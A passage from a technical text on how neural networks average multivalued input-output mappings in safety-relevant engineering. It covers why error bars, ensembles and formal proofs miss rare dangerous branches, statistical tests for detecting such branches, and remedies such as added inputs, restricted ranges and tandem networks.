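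Baattrup and colleagues found the same reversal in a realistic problem from particle physics. They reconstructed pairs of top quarks from about 950,000 simulated collisions, in which two neutrinos escape the detector. For one angle with several plausible values, a squared-error network had an error of 1.506, compared with 1.780 for a model that returned a full distribution. They also compared a histogram of each model's answers with a histogram of the true values, using a mismatch score that should be about 99 for a perfect model. The squared-error network scored 14,901, and the distributional model scored 262.

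The distortion has a simple cause. The total variance of the outputs splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{var}(t) = \operatorname{var}(m(x)) + \text{average of } \operatorname{var}(t\mid x).$$

The predictions m(x) therefore vary less than the real outputs unless the input determines the output exactly. They underrepresent extreme values the most. Someone who counts how often the pressure network's output exceeds 0.80 over a year will probably count zero, although the real pressure exceeds 0.80 about once in every 1,000 readings.

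### Agreement within an ensemble

Ten well-trained networks for the pressure data would all return about 0.312, and their agreement would not reveal the stuck valve, just as it did not reveal the two gears. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which covers networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that an ensemble whose members converge to similar solutions gives narrow error bars even when their shared prediction is wrong.

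Close agreement between ensemble members seems to be common. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested ensembles of networks for data structured as linked nodes. In classification, disagreement between the members rarely exceeded a tenth of its possible maximum. The members also kept agreeing when the test data differed from the training data and their errors grew.

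Disagreement between models is not a dependable warning either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that, for a simple linear model with more parameters than examples, the disagreement comes from the random starting weights and its size depends on a setting the developer chose. When the training objective determines the prediction, the disagreement collapses. This second case applies to plentiful data with several branches, because squared error then has a definite optimum.

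In some ensembles, each member predicts a variance as well as a mean. *Position* (2025), a critique of methods for estimating uncertainty, trained such an ensemble on data with almost no noise. The ensemble's mean prediction was biased, and the bias appeared in the predicted variances as if it were noise in the data, while disagreement between the members stayed low. When an input has several valid outputs, a developer could make the same mistake and conclude that the sensor is noisy and the model is fine.

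A Bayesian network, which averages over all plausible weights instead of a handful, has the same problem. In *Probabilistic Regression via Neural Network Ensembles*, Winheim, Amirkhanian and colleagues trained one with 50 hidden units on data that had several branches in the middle of the input range. The network averaged the branches. The researchers attribute this to the assumption of Gaussian noise in training, which more flexibility elsewhere in the model can't overcome. They also show that an ensemble can reproduce separate branches if its training compares the set of its members' outputs with the recorded outputs.

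### Proofs about the network's output

Formal verification can prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a given range, while testing covers only some of those inputs. For the pressure network, a verification tool might prove that the output never exceeds 0.40.

The proof would be correct, but the pressure in the vessel would still exceed 0.80 once in 1,000 readings, because the theorem is about the network's output f(x), not the real pressure t. Averaging pulls the outputs away from the extremes, which makes such a theorem easier to prove. Any conclusion about the vessel would need a further premise about how far t can be from f(x), and that premise is false here if it comes from the error bars in the table.

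Proofs are more useful when the output is an action. An attempt to prove that the vehicle's planned path always clears the obstacle would correctly fail, because the path goes through it.

### What error bars reveal

A network can learn a separate error bar for each input. It needs two outputs, m(x) and s(x), and a training loss that is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian probability. Apart from a constant, the loss for one example is

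$$\ln s(x) + \frac{(t-m(x))^2}{2s(x)^2}.$$

A large s(x) reduces the penalty for a big error but adds to the first term, so raising it lowers the loss only where errors are large. *Beyond the Mean* notes that this gives ambiguous inputs a high predicted variance. At the two-branch pressure reading, a well-trained network of this type would return a standard deviation of 0.089, three times its value elsewhere. A pooled variance would not give this warning.

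However, the warning is ambiguous, because a faulty sensor with ordinary noise of 0.089 would produce the same error bar. The warning also gets weaker as the dangerous branch gets rarer. If the valve stuck once in 1,000 times at this reading instead of once in 50, the standard deviation would be only 0.035, which is close enough to 0.030 to be easily overlooked.

One can get more from the bar by giving up the Gaussian assumption. Cantelli's inequality states that, for any distribution at all, the probability of being at least k standard deviations above the mean is at most

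$$\frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

With k = 5.5 this gives about 3%, a valid upper limit on the true 2%. The limit falls slowly as the boundary gets farther away, so to guarantee a failure probability below 1 in 10,000, the boundary would have to be 100 standard deviations away. The formula also needs the variance for that particular input. With the pooled variance it gives 0.5%, which is below the true 2%.

Checking how often the bars contain the recorded value will not expose the problem. A bar of two standard deviations either side of the prediction should cover about 95% of outcomes. At the two-branch reading, the bar from 0.13 to 0.49 covers 98%, so it appears slightly cautious, but nearly all of the remaining 2% are dangerous. In the square-root experiment of Baattrup and colleagues, a network with input-dependent Gaussian bars passed this kind of check with a better score than the mixture density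 network, even though its 90% intervals spanned most of the range from −5 to 5. The mixture density network's intervals were much narrower and split into two pieces, one around each root.

Widening all the bars has a similar drawback. In the pressure example, they would have to extend 5.5 standard deviations to reach the boundary, or 13.8 with a pooled variance. Bars that wide would also cross the boundary at many harmless readings, so operators would learn to ignore them.

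The thesis concludes that the failure probability accounts for every hazard in the data. This conclusion depends on Fischer's condition that developers deal with multivalued data before computing error bars. Narrow error bars cannot establish that a developer has met this condition. In the pressure example, the pooled error bar is narrow because the developer did not deal with the multivalued data first.

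## How to find out whether a mapping is multivalued

A developer can look for branches in the description of the problem, in the recorded data and in the errors of a trained network. The description is the best place to start because checking it takes the least effort. As Paven points out, a developer who discovers the branches only after training has lost the time spent designing and training the network. Each check can both raise false alarms and miss real branches, so the developer also needs to know what else could produce the same result.

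### Questions about the problem

If a network has to recover causes from effects, an assessor can often tell from the forward relation, without any data, whether there are several answers. With one input and one output, the inverse is multivalued if the slope of the forward relation changes sign within the operating range. In Bishop's artificial data, the slope of x with respect to t is 1 + 0.6π cos(2πt), which varies between −0.9 and 2.9, so some values of x must have several values of t.

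An unrecorded state is harder to spot. One way to find one is to list every state the equipment can be in, such as the gear, the position of each valve or the type of recorder. If the output depends on a state that the inputs don't determine, the mapping probably has branches. Safety engineers may already have such a list in a failure mode analysis, which sets out how each part can fail.

The developer can ask those who supplied the data whether people chose freely. If the records show who made each choice, the developer can also fit a simple model to each person's records and compare the results.

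These questions can raise false alarms, because an inverse problem may have only one answer within the operating range. The robot arm's joint limits, for example, allow it to reach some targets in only one way. The questions also miss any state that nobody thinks of, such as the sleep project's recorders, which would have been easy to leave off the list.

Under Fischer's guidelines for assessors, a developer who knows that the problem is an inverse one should either model all the branches or deliberately use only one of them. If a multivalued mapping is merely possible, the developer has to test for it.

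### Repeated measurements at one input

The most direct test is to hold the inputs fixed and measure the output many times. A single-valued mapping gives one cluster of outputs, about as wide as the measurement noise.

The number of measurements depends on the rarest branch that matters. If a branch has probability p, then n independent measurements all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one sighting, one needs

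$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

In the pressure example, the stuck valve has a probability of 0.02, so this takes 149 measurements at the same sensor reading. Even then, a single high pressure could be a recording error. Three high pressures close together would be better evidence, but it takes 313 measurements to have a 95% chance of seeing at least three.

By the same formula, if 149 measurements form a single cluster, there could still be another branch with a probability of up to 2%. Ruling out a dangerous branch more common than 1 in 10,000, the upper limit for safety integrity level 4, would take about 30,000 measurements at that one input.

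The measurements must also be independent. If the valve sticks for days at a time, 149 readings from one afternoon amount to a single observation of the valve. Readings spread over different days, operators and operating conditions are better.

This test rarely gives false alarms, but one can occur if a technician recalibrated the output sensor halfway through data collection, so that the readings form two clusters although the vessel has only one pressure. The developer should still correct this before training, because a network would average the two calibrations as it averages real branches.

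### Similar inputs with distant outputs

Recorded data rarely contain exact repeats. The usual substitute is to look for records with nearly identical inputs and very different outputs.

Paven proposed a simple version of this search. For each record, the method finds the record with the nearest input and calculates the distance between the two outputs, which Paven calls the *delta value*. If the mapping is single-valued and smooth, and the data are dense, the delta values come mainly from noise. With Gaussian noise, their histogram looks like the right half of a bell curve. If the mapping has several branches, some records have their nearest neighbour on another branch, and these pairs have much larger delta values.

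If an input has two branches with probabilities p and 1 − p, a record and its nearest neighbour lie on different branches with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% when the branches are equally common and about 4% for the stuck valve. Only 5% of inputs in the pressure example have two branches, so about 2 pairs in 1,000 lie on different branches. The outputs in these pairs differ by about 0.60, whereas noise alone produces differences with a standard deviation of 0.042. A developer with 10,000 records would find about 20 delta values far above the rest. These are obvious in a list of the largest values but barely change the shape of the histogram.

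Paven found other problems with the histogram. In one artificial example, the delta values formed two groups near any given input, but the histogram for the whole data set had only one peak because the distance between the branches varied with the input. The histogram can also miss branches that occur only in a small region. Outliers and gaps in the data cause false alarms, since the nearest record across a gap may be far away. Paven tried the method only on simple artificial data, and Fischer later judged it not very effective.

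The developer should do this search before removing any outliers. Paven warns that rare failures can look exactly like outliers and recommends using knowledge of the system to decide which points to discard. Fischer suggests replacing an outlying value with the variable's mean when data are scarce. In the pressure data, this would turn a reading of 0.90 into an ordinary one and erase the evidence of the stuck valve. Plotting the suspicious points together helps distinguish recording errors, which tend to be scattered, from a branch, where similar inputs give similar outputs.

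### Difference quotients

Huang divides the gap between two outputs by the gap between their inputs:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert}{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert}.$$

Suppose one car is doing 60.0 km/h in fourth gear at 2,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), and another is doing 60.1 km/h in second gear at about 4,000 rpm. Dividing the difference in engine speed by the difference in road speed gives about 20,000 rpm per km/h. Within second gear, engine speed rises by only about 67 rpm per km/h, so the two records clearly contradict each other.

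The quotient also produces false alarms. If the engine speed in each gear has a standard deviation of 200, two readings in the same gear typically differ by about 200. If their road speeds are 0.1 km/h apart, noise alone gives a quotient of about 2,000, and the quotient grows as the inputs get closer. A single-valued mapping with a sudden step also has large quotients.

Huang's clustering method, published in August 2026, uses the quotient to sort records into branches before training. The user sets the number of clusters, and the program starts each cluster with a randomly chosen record. It then takes the remaining records one at a time and calculates each one's quotient with every record already in a cluster. The record goes into the cluster where its largest quotient is smallest, which tends to separate records that contradict each other. The method needs about n²/2 comparisons for n records,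 which took seconds in Huang's experiments.

A second network then learns the output from the input and the cluster label. In the test with five true branches, Huang used eight clusters and 2,500 records. The average squared distance to the nearest right answer was 0.19, compared with 0.09 for a network that received the true branch and 1.33 for an ordinary single-valued network. Random labels gave 1.08, so most of the improvement came from the clustering. But the clusters still mixed branches. In the test with ten branches and 20 clusters, the most common branch made up only 36% of a cluster on average, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

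These results show that the method can separate branches, but they don't show that it can detect them. It returns eight clusters if the user asks for eight, even when the mapping is single-valued. The largest quotient remaining within a cluster doesn't work as a warning sign either. It rose from 5.3 to 16.9 as the data grew from 400 to 2,500 records, because a contradictory pair is more likely to end up in the same cluster when there are more records. To detect branches, a developer could also run the method on simulated data with the same noise but only one branch, and compare the results.

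Huang's data also favoured the method because every input occurred five or ten times with tiny changes, once for each branch, which is rare in real data. The clusters also depend on the random starting records, so it would be sensible to repeat the sorting several times.

### Tests for more than one peak

A developer can use Hartigan's dip test to check whether the outputs collected for one input, or for a small neighbourhood of inputs, form more than one peak. The test starts from the outputs' cumulative distribution, which gives the share of outputs below each value. It finds the closest cumulative curve of a distribution with only one peak and measures the largest vertical gap between the two curves. If this gap, called the dip, is larger than chance would explain, the outputs probably form more than one peak.

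For two narrow branches, the dip is about half the probability of the less common one. Two equally likely branches have a dip of about 0.25, which a few dozen observations can reveal. The stuck valve's dip is only about 0.01, while the random error in a cumulative curve based on 149 observations can be around 0.04, so the test would probably miss the valve even if three high pressures stood out clearly on a plot. Detecting a dip of 0.01 would take thousands of observations at that input.

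The test also misses branches that overlap, as they do at x = 0.5 in Bishop's artificial data. The sum of two equally weighted bell curves of the same width has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

False alarms have several causes. A test at the 5% level can raise up to about 50 false alarms in 1,000 single-valued neighbourhoods. An instrument that rounds its readings coarsely produces separate spikes, which the test can count as branches. If the inputs in a neighbourhood happen to form two groups, the outputs may too.

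*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), a paper on errors in image classifiers, uses the dip test and a separate measure of heavy tails (an excess of extreme values). Separating the two makes sense because a distribution can have heavy tails but only one peak. The dip test works on one number per observation, so the paper applies it along the direction in which each category's data vary most. Branches can also differ in another direction, so for a robot arm it would be safer to test each joint angle separately.

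### Why many inputs make this harder

Plotting the data usually reveals branches when there are only one or two inputs. With more inputs, the data become too sparse for this. For example, dividing each of six inputs into ten intervals gives a million combinations, most of which will contain no records.

Searching for neighbours has the same problem. Suppose 10,000 records are spread evenly over a cube with one dimension for each input, and a developer wants 149 records near a given point. The neighbourhood must then contain 1.49% of the cube's volume. With d inputs, it has to cover a fraction 0.0149^(1/d) of the range of each input:

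| Number of inputs | Share of each input's range |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 20 | 81% |

With ten inputs, the "neighbours" are spread over two-thirds of each range. Their outputs may differ only because their inputs do, which causes false alarms. The same variation can fill the gap between two branches and hide them. Real inputs are often correlated, so the problem is usually less severe than in the table, but a developer should always check how far away the neighbours are.

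Paven suggested plotting the delta values against the first principal component, the direction in which the inputs vary most, but did not test this. Reducing the inputs loses information and can even create branches if the developer searches for neighbours after the reduction. For example, engine speed becomes multivalued if the reduction removes the gear.

### A diagnostic for robot demonstrations

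*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) presents a diagnostic that estimates how many distinct courses of action the demonstrations contain for a given robot state, correcting for differences between neighbours. The mapping's output here is the sequence of actions that follows, for example the next 10 or 30.

For each state, the program looks for similar states in other demonstrations of the same task, taking at most one from each so that a slow demonstration doesn't count more than once. Principal component analysis then reduces each sequence of actions to two numbers.

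Next, the program fits a mixture of up to 20 bell curves to the states and actions together. It chooses the number of curves using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that balances closeness of fit against the number of parameters. The fitted mixture describes how the actions change with the state, so the program can calculate the distribution of actions at the exact state in question. This removes much of the variation that comes only from slight differences between the neighbouring states.

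Finally, the program draws 4,096 samples from this distribution, moves each one uphill to a peak, and counts the peaks reached by at least 2.5% of the samples. Datres and colleagues count peaks instead of bell curves because one lopsided branch may need several curves to fit it.

The diagnostic gave estimates of 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92 routes for four simulated navigation tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 known routes, respectively. The conditions were favourable because each task had 1,000 demonstrations and the test used only their starting states.

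The estimate depends on how many future actions it covers and on the search radius. For a surgical robot that could grasp tissue on either side of a sensitive area, the estimate was 1.47 for the next 10 actions and 2.27 for the next 30, although there were only two strategies. For a set of kitchen tasks, with 30 actions, it was 1.00 at a radius of 0.3, 1.23 at 0.5 and 1.15 at 1.0. A developer should therefore try several settings before concluding that there is only one branch.

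The diagnostic as published would discard a branch with a probability of 2%, because its cutoff is 2.5%. It also leaves out states with fewer than two neighbouring demonstrations, and hazards often occur in such rare situations. Averages over a whole data set can also hide branches. If 3% of the states have two branches and the others have one, the average is 1.03, which looks almost single-valued. A list of the states with more than one peak is more useful for a safety assessment.

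False alarms can occur if the recorded state omits something the robot's camera shows. Two demonstrations may then appear to take different actions in the same state, although the images would show that the states differed.

### Quantile plots of a trained network's errors

If the checks on the data are inconclusive, the developer can train an ordinary network and examine its errors. These should be measured on records kept out of training, because a network that has memorised its training examples has small errors on them in every branch.

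Paven notes that an error distribution with several peaks suggests a multivalued mapping. Fischer recommends a *normal quantile plot*, which compares the sorted errors with those expected from a Gaussian sample of the same size. Gaussian errors lie close to a straight line. Two equally common branches give two groups of points with a jump between them, and a rare branch gives a few points far from one end of the line.

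A quantile plot of the errors can be easier to interpret than a histogram. Fischer trained a network on 100 points from a sine wave with Gaussian noise. The histogram of its errors did not look much like a bell curve, but the quantile plot was straight. However, the plot also bent when the network extrapolated beyond its training inputs or had not trained long enough, so a bend does not necessarily mean that the mapping has several branches.

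The plot can miss branches because it combines the errors from all inputs. If the gap between the branches varies from input to input, the groups of errors can merge into what looks like a single distribution with long tails.

Fischer also recommends the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the errors' cumulative distribution and that of the assumed noise. With 1,000 errors, the gap must exceed 0.043 to be significant at the 5% level. The test is much less sensitive to the extremes of the distribution than to the middle, so it is poorly suited to finding rare branches. Another of Fischer's tests, which checks whether the errors average zero, doesn't help to find branches, because a network that returns the conditional mean has an average error of zero however many branches there are.

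### A second network for the size and shape of the errors

A quantile plot doesn't show which inputs have large errors. A second network can learn this from the squared errors of the first. Since training on squared error produces a conditional mean, the second network learns the average squared error for each input. If the first network has converged, this average is the variance.

Nix and Weigend (1994), in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, estimated the variance for each input by maximum likelihood. In their laser recordings, the measurement noise came from rounding, so they knew its size and could compare the error bars with it to see where the model was wrong. A developer can make the same comparison for any sensor with known noise. If the pressure sensor has a standard deviation of 0.03 and the second network returns 0.089, something other than sensor noise must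 be contributing to the errors.

*Error Estimation by Series Association for Neural Network Systems* gives the second network the main network's output as well as the original inputs, and tests this arrangement on fault diagnosis in nuclear power plants. *Learning ambiguous functions by neural networks* (2013) applies a second network to a mapping with known branches. In a particle detector, each wire measures how far away a particle passed, but not on which side. The first network made some very large errors in predicting the particle's direction, and the second predicted a high uncertainty for the cases with the largest errors.

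Variance doesn't distinguish between two branches and ordinary noise of the same size. For this, one can use the *kurtosis*, which describes the shape of the distribution:

$$\kappa(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(t-m)^4\mid x]}{\left(\mathbb{E}[(t-m)^2\mid x]\right)^2}.$$

The numerator is the *fourth moment*, and the denominator is the square of the variance. The developer can train another network on the fourth powers of the errors and divide its output by the squared variance. *Functional Moments Regression* (2026) estimates the same ratio with regression formulas instead of networks. It repeats the calculation on random resamples of the study's participants to measure the uncertainty, which seems worth doing with networks too.

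Gaussian noise has a kurtosis of 3, whatever its width. The lowest possible value is 1 because, as *Regularizing by the Variance of the Activations' Sample-Variances* (2018) notes, the fourth moment is never below the square of the variance. Two equal, narrow branches come close to this minimum. If they lie at +1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance is 1.01 and the fourth moment is

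$$1 + 6(0.1)^2 + 3(0.1)^4 = 1.0603,$$

so the kurtosis is 1.0603/1.01², or about 1.04.

More generally, suppose two branches are a distance Δ apart and have probabilities p and q = 1 − p. If both have Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, the kurtosis is

$$\kappa = 3 + \frac{pq(1-6pq)\Delta^4}{(pq\Delta^2+s^2)^2}.$$

In the pressure example, Δ is 0.60 and s is 0.03. Changing only the probability of the high-pressure branch gives the following values.

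| Probability of the high-pressure branch | Standard deviation | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 | 1.04 |
| 21% | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 7.8 |
| 2% | 0.089 | 38 |
| 0.1% | 0.035 | 84 |

A low kurtosis is therefore a sign of evenly balanced branches, and a very high one can be a sign of a rare branch. A kurtosis between these extremes may not reveal the branches. When the less common branch has a probability of about 21%, 1 − 6pq is zero and the kurtosis is 3, the same as for Gaussian noise, however far apart the branches are.

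With the stuck valve at 2%, the high-pressure readings contribute 99.9% of the fourth moment. A developer who knows only that the kurtosis is 38 might reasonably conclude that the sensor occasionally produces outliers. Heavy-tailed noise, or a mixture of accurate and inaccurate sensors, can also have a high kurtosis without any branches. Uniform noise, such as rounding error, has a low kurtosis of 1.8. No symmetric distribution with a single peak has a lower kurtosis, so a reliable estimate near 1 is much stronger evidence of branches than one near 1.8.

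Rare branches also make the kurtosis hard to estimate. If none of the available records include the stuck valve, the estimate will be close to 3. If a few do, the fourth power of the error is about 0.12 for those records and a few millionths for most others. The network that learns the fourth powers may smooth out these isolated values. The developer should therefore look individually at the records with the largest errors and check whether they have similar inputs or outputs, or coincide with entries in the maintenance log.

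### The forward model and retraining

If a reliable forward model exists, the developer can feed the network's answer into it and compare the result with the original input. A mismatch larger than the forward noise means the answer is invalid. This check detects when the network has averaged the robot arm's two solutions, because the averaged joint angles make the hand miss the target.

Poor training or an inaccurate forward model can also cause a mismatch. To check the forward model, the developer can feed it recorded outputs for similar inputs. If these match but the network's answer does not, the forward model is probably sound. The developer still has to distinguish averaging from poor training, for instance by plotting the recorded outputs around the network's answer.

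The check misses branches when their average happens to be valid, as at x = 0.5 in Bishop's artificial data. It also misses them when the network returns only one of the valid branches, which matters if the network is supposed to report the actual state of a plant.

A developer can also use a forward model to search for the other answers directly, by starting from many outputs and adjusting each one until the model's prediction is as close as possible to the required input. At x = 0.5, this search can find all three values of t.

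*Reconstruction of sequential data with density models* (2011) points out that one can never be sure this search has found every answer, and that some runs end at a value that is not an answer. For the equation x³ − x = 2, a run that starts at 0.5 or below ends at about −0.58, where the left-hand side is only about 0.4. The actual solution is about 1.52. The developer therefore has to check every result by substituting it into the forward model. If 2% of random starting points lead to a particular answer, the earlier formula for repeated measurements gives 149 starting points for a 95% chance of finding it.

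Retraining the network from different starting weights is easy but less informative. As with an ensemble, the networks can give similar outputs even when the mapping has several branches. Different outputs may come from branches, as in Bishop's inverse problem, or from scarce data or incomplete training.

Retraining with absolute error can reveal more when two branches are equally common, because different runs may settle on different values between them. It does not help with the stuck valve, because the median pressure is about 0.30 in every run.

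### Comparing a small mixture density network with one bell curve

Fischer's guidelines recommend modelling the whole conditional distribution whenever a mapping might be multivalued. A small mixture density network with a few bell curves is a practical choice. The developer compares it with a network that returns a single bell curve whose mean and width depend on the input.

The developer trains both networks on the same records, then calculates each network's average log-likelihood on held-out records. This is the average logarithm of the probability density that the network assigns to the recorded output, and a higher value means that it describes the data better. Held-out records matter because a mixture has more parameters and can nearly always fit its training data more closely.

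*Quantifying Multimodality in World Models* (2021) illustrates the approach with data from an inverted, noisy sine wave, where some inputs have one valid output and others have several. An ordinary network trained with squared error could not represent the data, but a mixture density network with five bell curves could.

At the two-branch pressure reading, the best possible mixture has an average log-likelihood about 0.99 higher than the best single bell curve. About two-thirds of this advantage comes from the ordinary readings near 0.30. To account for the rare high pressures, the single curve has to be three times as wide as the noise, so it describes the ordinary readings badly. Over all inputs, the advantage averages about 0.05 per record, which adds up to 50 for a test set of 1,000 and would be strong evidence against a single bell curve.

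The advantage depends on the training data containing enough examples of the stuck valve. Only 1 record in 1,000 comes from the high-pressure branch, so a developer needs 2,995 independent records for a 95% chance of having at least one from that branch. A network is unlikely to learn a branch from one example. Training can also end in a poor solution that leaves out a branch, so the developer should train the mixture several times before accepting a negative result.

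A higher likelihood does not prove that there are branches. If the noise has heavy tails, a mixture can fit better than a single bell curve by combining a narrow and a wide one at the same centre. The developer therefore has to plot the predicted distribution and check for separate peaks with improbable values between them. Comparing the mixture with a single heavy-tailed distribution, such as Student's t, also helps. If the peaks are real, the developer should keep the conditional model under Fischer's guidelines and not return to a single-valued network.

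## Making the problem single-valued

A developer who finds several branches can still use an ordinary network by changing the problem so that each input has only one valid output. The developer can add inputs, narrow the operating range, fix a convention or train on a single branch. An assessor then has to check that the change removed the ambiguity from the real system and not just from the training data.

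### Control and estimation

Dropping a branch can be acceptable in a control task, where the network proposes an action, but it is risky in an estimation task (including diagnosis), where the network reports a state that already exists. A developer can drop the elbow-down solutions from a robot arm's training data, and the arm will still reach most of its targets. If the developer drops the stuck-valve cases from the pressure data, the real valve can still be stuck. Dropping them also removes a warning sign, because a network that learns its own error bars would no longer return a wider one at the pressure reading that has two valid outputs.

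Some control tasks require an estimate of the machine's present state. For example, the position of an actuator made of shape-memory alloy, a metal that changes shape when heated, depends on its past temperatures and loads. *Toward Shape Memory Alloy Actuation in Exoskeletons* warns that ignoring this hysteresis causes control errors and, in extreme cases, makes the control loop unstable. The right amount of heating depends on the metal's present state, so a command that suits another state may fail. A developer can safely drop all but one branch only if the remaining branch works in every state the machine could be in.

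### Adding the missing variable or recent history

Adding an input is usually the best remedy, for estimation as much as for control, because it supplies the missing information. But it may remove only part of the ambiguity. Suppose the pressure vessel gets a valve sensor that detects nine out of ten stuck valves and never raises a false alarm. When this sensor reports no fault at the two-branch reading, the probability of high pressure is about 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 50. The mapping still has two branches, and the dangerous one is now harder to find in the data. The developer should repeat the checks for branches with the new input included.

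When a system has hysteresis, the information missing from the input is the system's history. *Probabilistic Hysteresis Factor Prediction for Electric Vehicle Batteries with Graphite Anodes* (Yu, Kleine and colleagues, 2026) studies car batteries whose resting voltage, at the same charge level, is higher after charging than after discharging. At 3.5 volts, such a battery could be 10% or 20% full. If both cases were equally common, a network with only the voltage as input would return 15%.

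Knowing the direction of the current does not make the problem single-valued, because the battery can also be in a state between the charging and discharging curves. Yu and colleagues describe this state with a number from −1 to 1, which they predict from recent current, voltage and temperature. They exclude the battery's charge level from the inputs because the number they are predicting influences that level. They also predict a distribution instead of a single value, so they don't assume that the recent measurements remove all the uncertainty.

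Shafiei Dizaji and Shafiei Dizaji (2026), in *Neural Network-Based Modeling of Hysteretic Systems*, review several ways to include the history. The simplest is to add past inputs and outputs. If k numbers the time steps, the network then learns

$$t_k = F(x_k,\,x_{k-1},\,t_{k-1},\,\ldots).$$

During training, the past outputs fed to the network are measurements. In operation, the network may have only its own predictions, and the review warns that errors can then accumulate. If each step adds an error of 0.01 and carries over 90% of the previous error, the total approaches 0.1. Starting on the wrong branch could be worse. An engine-speed network might keep predicting fourth-gear speeds while the car is in second, because each prediction agrees with the one before. Tests should therefore run the network on its own predictions for long periods.

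How much history the network needs depends on whether the system's memory fades. *Versatile graceful degradation framework for bio-inspired proprioception with redundant soft sensors* describes a robot leg whose muscles and sensors have a combined response delay of 3.2 seconds. The leg's network trains on sequences of 150 time steps, which cover well over that delay. No fixed length would be enough for the magnetised steel bar, because the current that magnetised it may have flowed a year ago. *Accounting for Hysteresis and Eddy Currents in Finite Element Simulations* (2026), which models magnetic cores, rejects a fixed window for this reason and uses a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. The developer still has to make sure this state is correct after a restart.

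In some materials, the history matters only through *turning points*, where the input changed direction. According to the rules that Shafiei Dizaji and Shafiei Dizaji attribute to Madelung, the curve that leaves a turning point depends only on that point. If the input reverses again and passes the earlier turning point, the material continues as if the small loop had never happened. A network for such a material needs the present input and the relevant turning point, however long ago it occurred. If the response also depends on how fast the input changes, the network needs that rate too. In one example from the review, a network without the rate had a very large error, while with the rate the mean squared error was about 0.002, even in a test at different frequencies.

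### Restricting the operating range

A developer can also use the network only where there is a single branch. In Bishop's artificial data, inputs below about 0.41 would have only one output if there were no noise. But the noise can be as large as 0.1, so the other branches can produce inputs as low as about 0.31, which has to be the limit. A program can check each input before using the network and switch to a fallback, such as an alarm, if the input is above the limit.

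This check works only if the input shows which range the system is in. A program can't enforce a limit such as "fourth gear only" from the road speed, because the car can also do 60 km/h in second gear. The program would need a gear signal, which could then become another input. The alternative is a physical restriction, such as an interlock that keeps the car out of second gear.

In control, the developer can limit the network's output instead. Obeed and Jian (2026), in *Learning While Searching*, do this in the last layer of a network that designs components to produce a required response. For an elbow restricted to between 90° and 180°, the same method gives

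$$\theta_2 = 90^\circ + \frac{90^\circ}{1+e^{-h}},$$

where h is the last layer's raw output. Whatever the value of h, the network cannot return an elbow-down solution. When Obeed and Jian tried a competing method without such limits, its proposed designs left the permitted range for every target.

If the joint angles are drawn as in Bishop's experiment, the restricted arm would miss about 16% of the targets, because they can be reached only with the elbow down. DeMers and Kreutz-Delgado warn in *Learning Global Direct Inverse Kinematics* that choosing one solution in advance can drastically reduce an arm's dexterity.

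It is a mistake to limit an estimator's output unless the real system has the same limit. The pressure in a vessel can still exceed 0.80 even if the network estimating it cannot return more than 0.80.

### Fixing a convention

Sometimes the branches differ only in the numbering of identical parts. One of Obeed and Jian's test problems adds up five bell-shaped resonances, each with a height, a centre and a width. The order of the resonances doesn't affect the sum, so every response has 5! = 120 equivalent descriptions. Listing the resonances from the lowest centre to the highest leaves only one description. In a separate filter-design task with 15 corner points, Obeed and Jian gave each point its own interval along the filter's axis, which also fixes the order.

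Sorting loses no information if the parts are interchangeable, so it is legitimate for estimation too. It would not be legitimate for two pressure vessels, because an operator who saw the higher pressure listed first would know that one vessel was in danger but not which one.

A convention can also introduce a jump. Suppose a narrow spectral line lies just below a wide one, and the network lists the widths in order of position. If the lines move slightly and swap positions, the two widths in the output swap too. Near the crossing, a continuous network will return two medium widths, although neither line has one. Sorting by width would avoid this jump but create another where the widths are equal. The developer should choose an order whose ties are rare in operation, and test the network near those ties.

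For a free choice, such as the settings in an engine table, the convention can be a rule like "use the least fuel that meets the emissions limit". The developer must apply the rule to every training example. Deleting contradictory examples is much less effective. *Training deep neural networks for the inverse design of nanophotonic structures* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2017) describes a network trained to choose the layer thicknesses of a thin film that would transmit a required spectrum of light. Training barely improved after the researchers deleted examples whose spectra were too close to another example's, which left only 26.1% of the original 500,000. The remaining examples no longer contradicted each other directly, but neighbouring ones could still come from different branches.

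### Training on one branch through a forward model

If the forward problem has a single answer, the developer can let the training process choose a branch. Jordan and Rumelhart called this learning with a *distal teacher*, because the error comes from the result of the network's output and not from the output itself. For the arm, the result is the position of the hand. Fischer recommends the method when a developer wants only one branch, and gives a recipe:

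1. Train a forward network f to predict the hand's position from the joint angles, then freeze its weights.
2. Give a target position x to a second network g, the inverse network, which returns joint angles g(x).
3. Pass these angles through the forward network to predict where the hand would go.
4. Adjust the weights of the inverse network, and only those, to reduce the squared distance ‖f(g(x)) − x‖².
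5. Repeat the last three steps over the training targets, then discard the forward network.

Only the first step uses the recorded angles, so the inverse network doesn't have to reproduce them. The table below compares the two kinds of error for the target 0.917 from the shoulder. It assumes that both solutions are equally common in the data and that the forward network is exact.

| Arm position | Average squared error in the elbow angle (degrees²) | Squared distance from hand to target |
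|---|---|---|
| Elbow up, 120° | 7,200 | 0 |
| Straight, 180° | 3,600 | 0.0069 |
| Elbow down, 240° | 7,200 | 0 |

The error in ordinary training is lowest at the straight arm, whereas the error measured through the forward model is lowest at either valid solution. The slope of this second error is zero at the straight arm, so training could be slow there. But the straight arm is not a minimum, because bending the elbow in either direction, while keeping the hand in line with the target, brings the hand closer to the target.

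Liu and colleagues call the pair a *tandem network* and found that it trained well on the thin-film problem without any deletions. Obeed and Jian compared the two methods on three simulated design problems, each with 8,000 training examples. They ran the resulting designs through the true simulator and measured the average squared error of the response.

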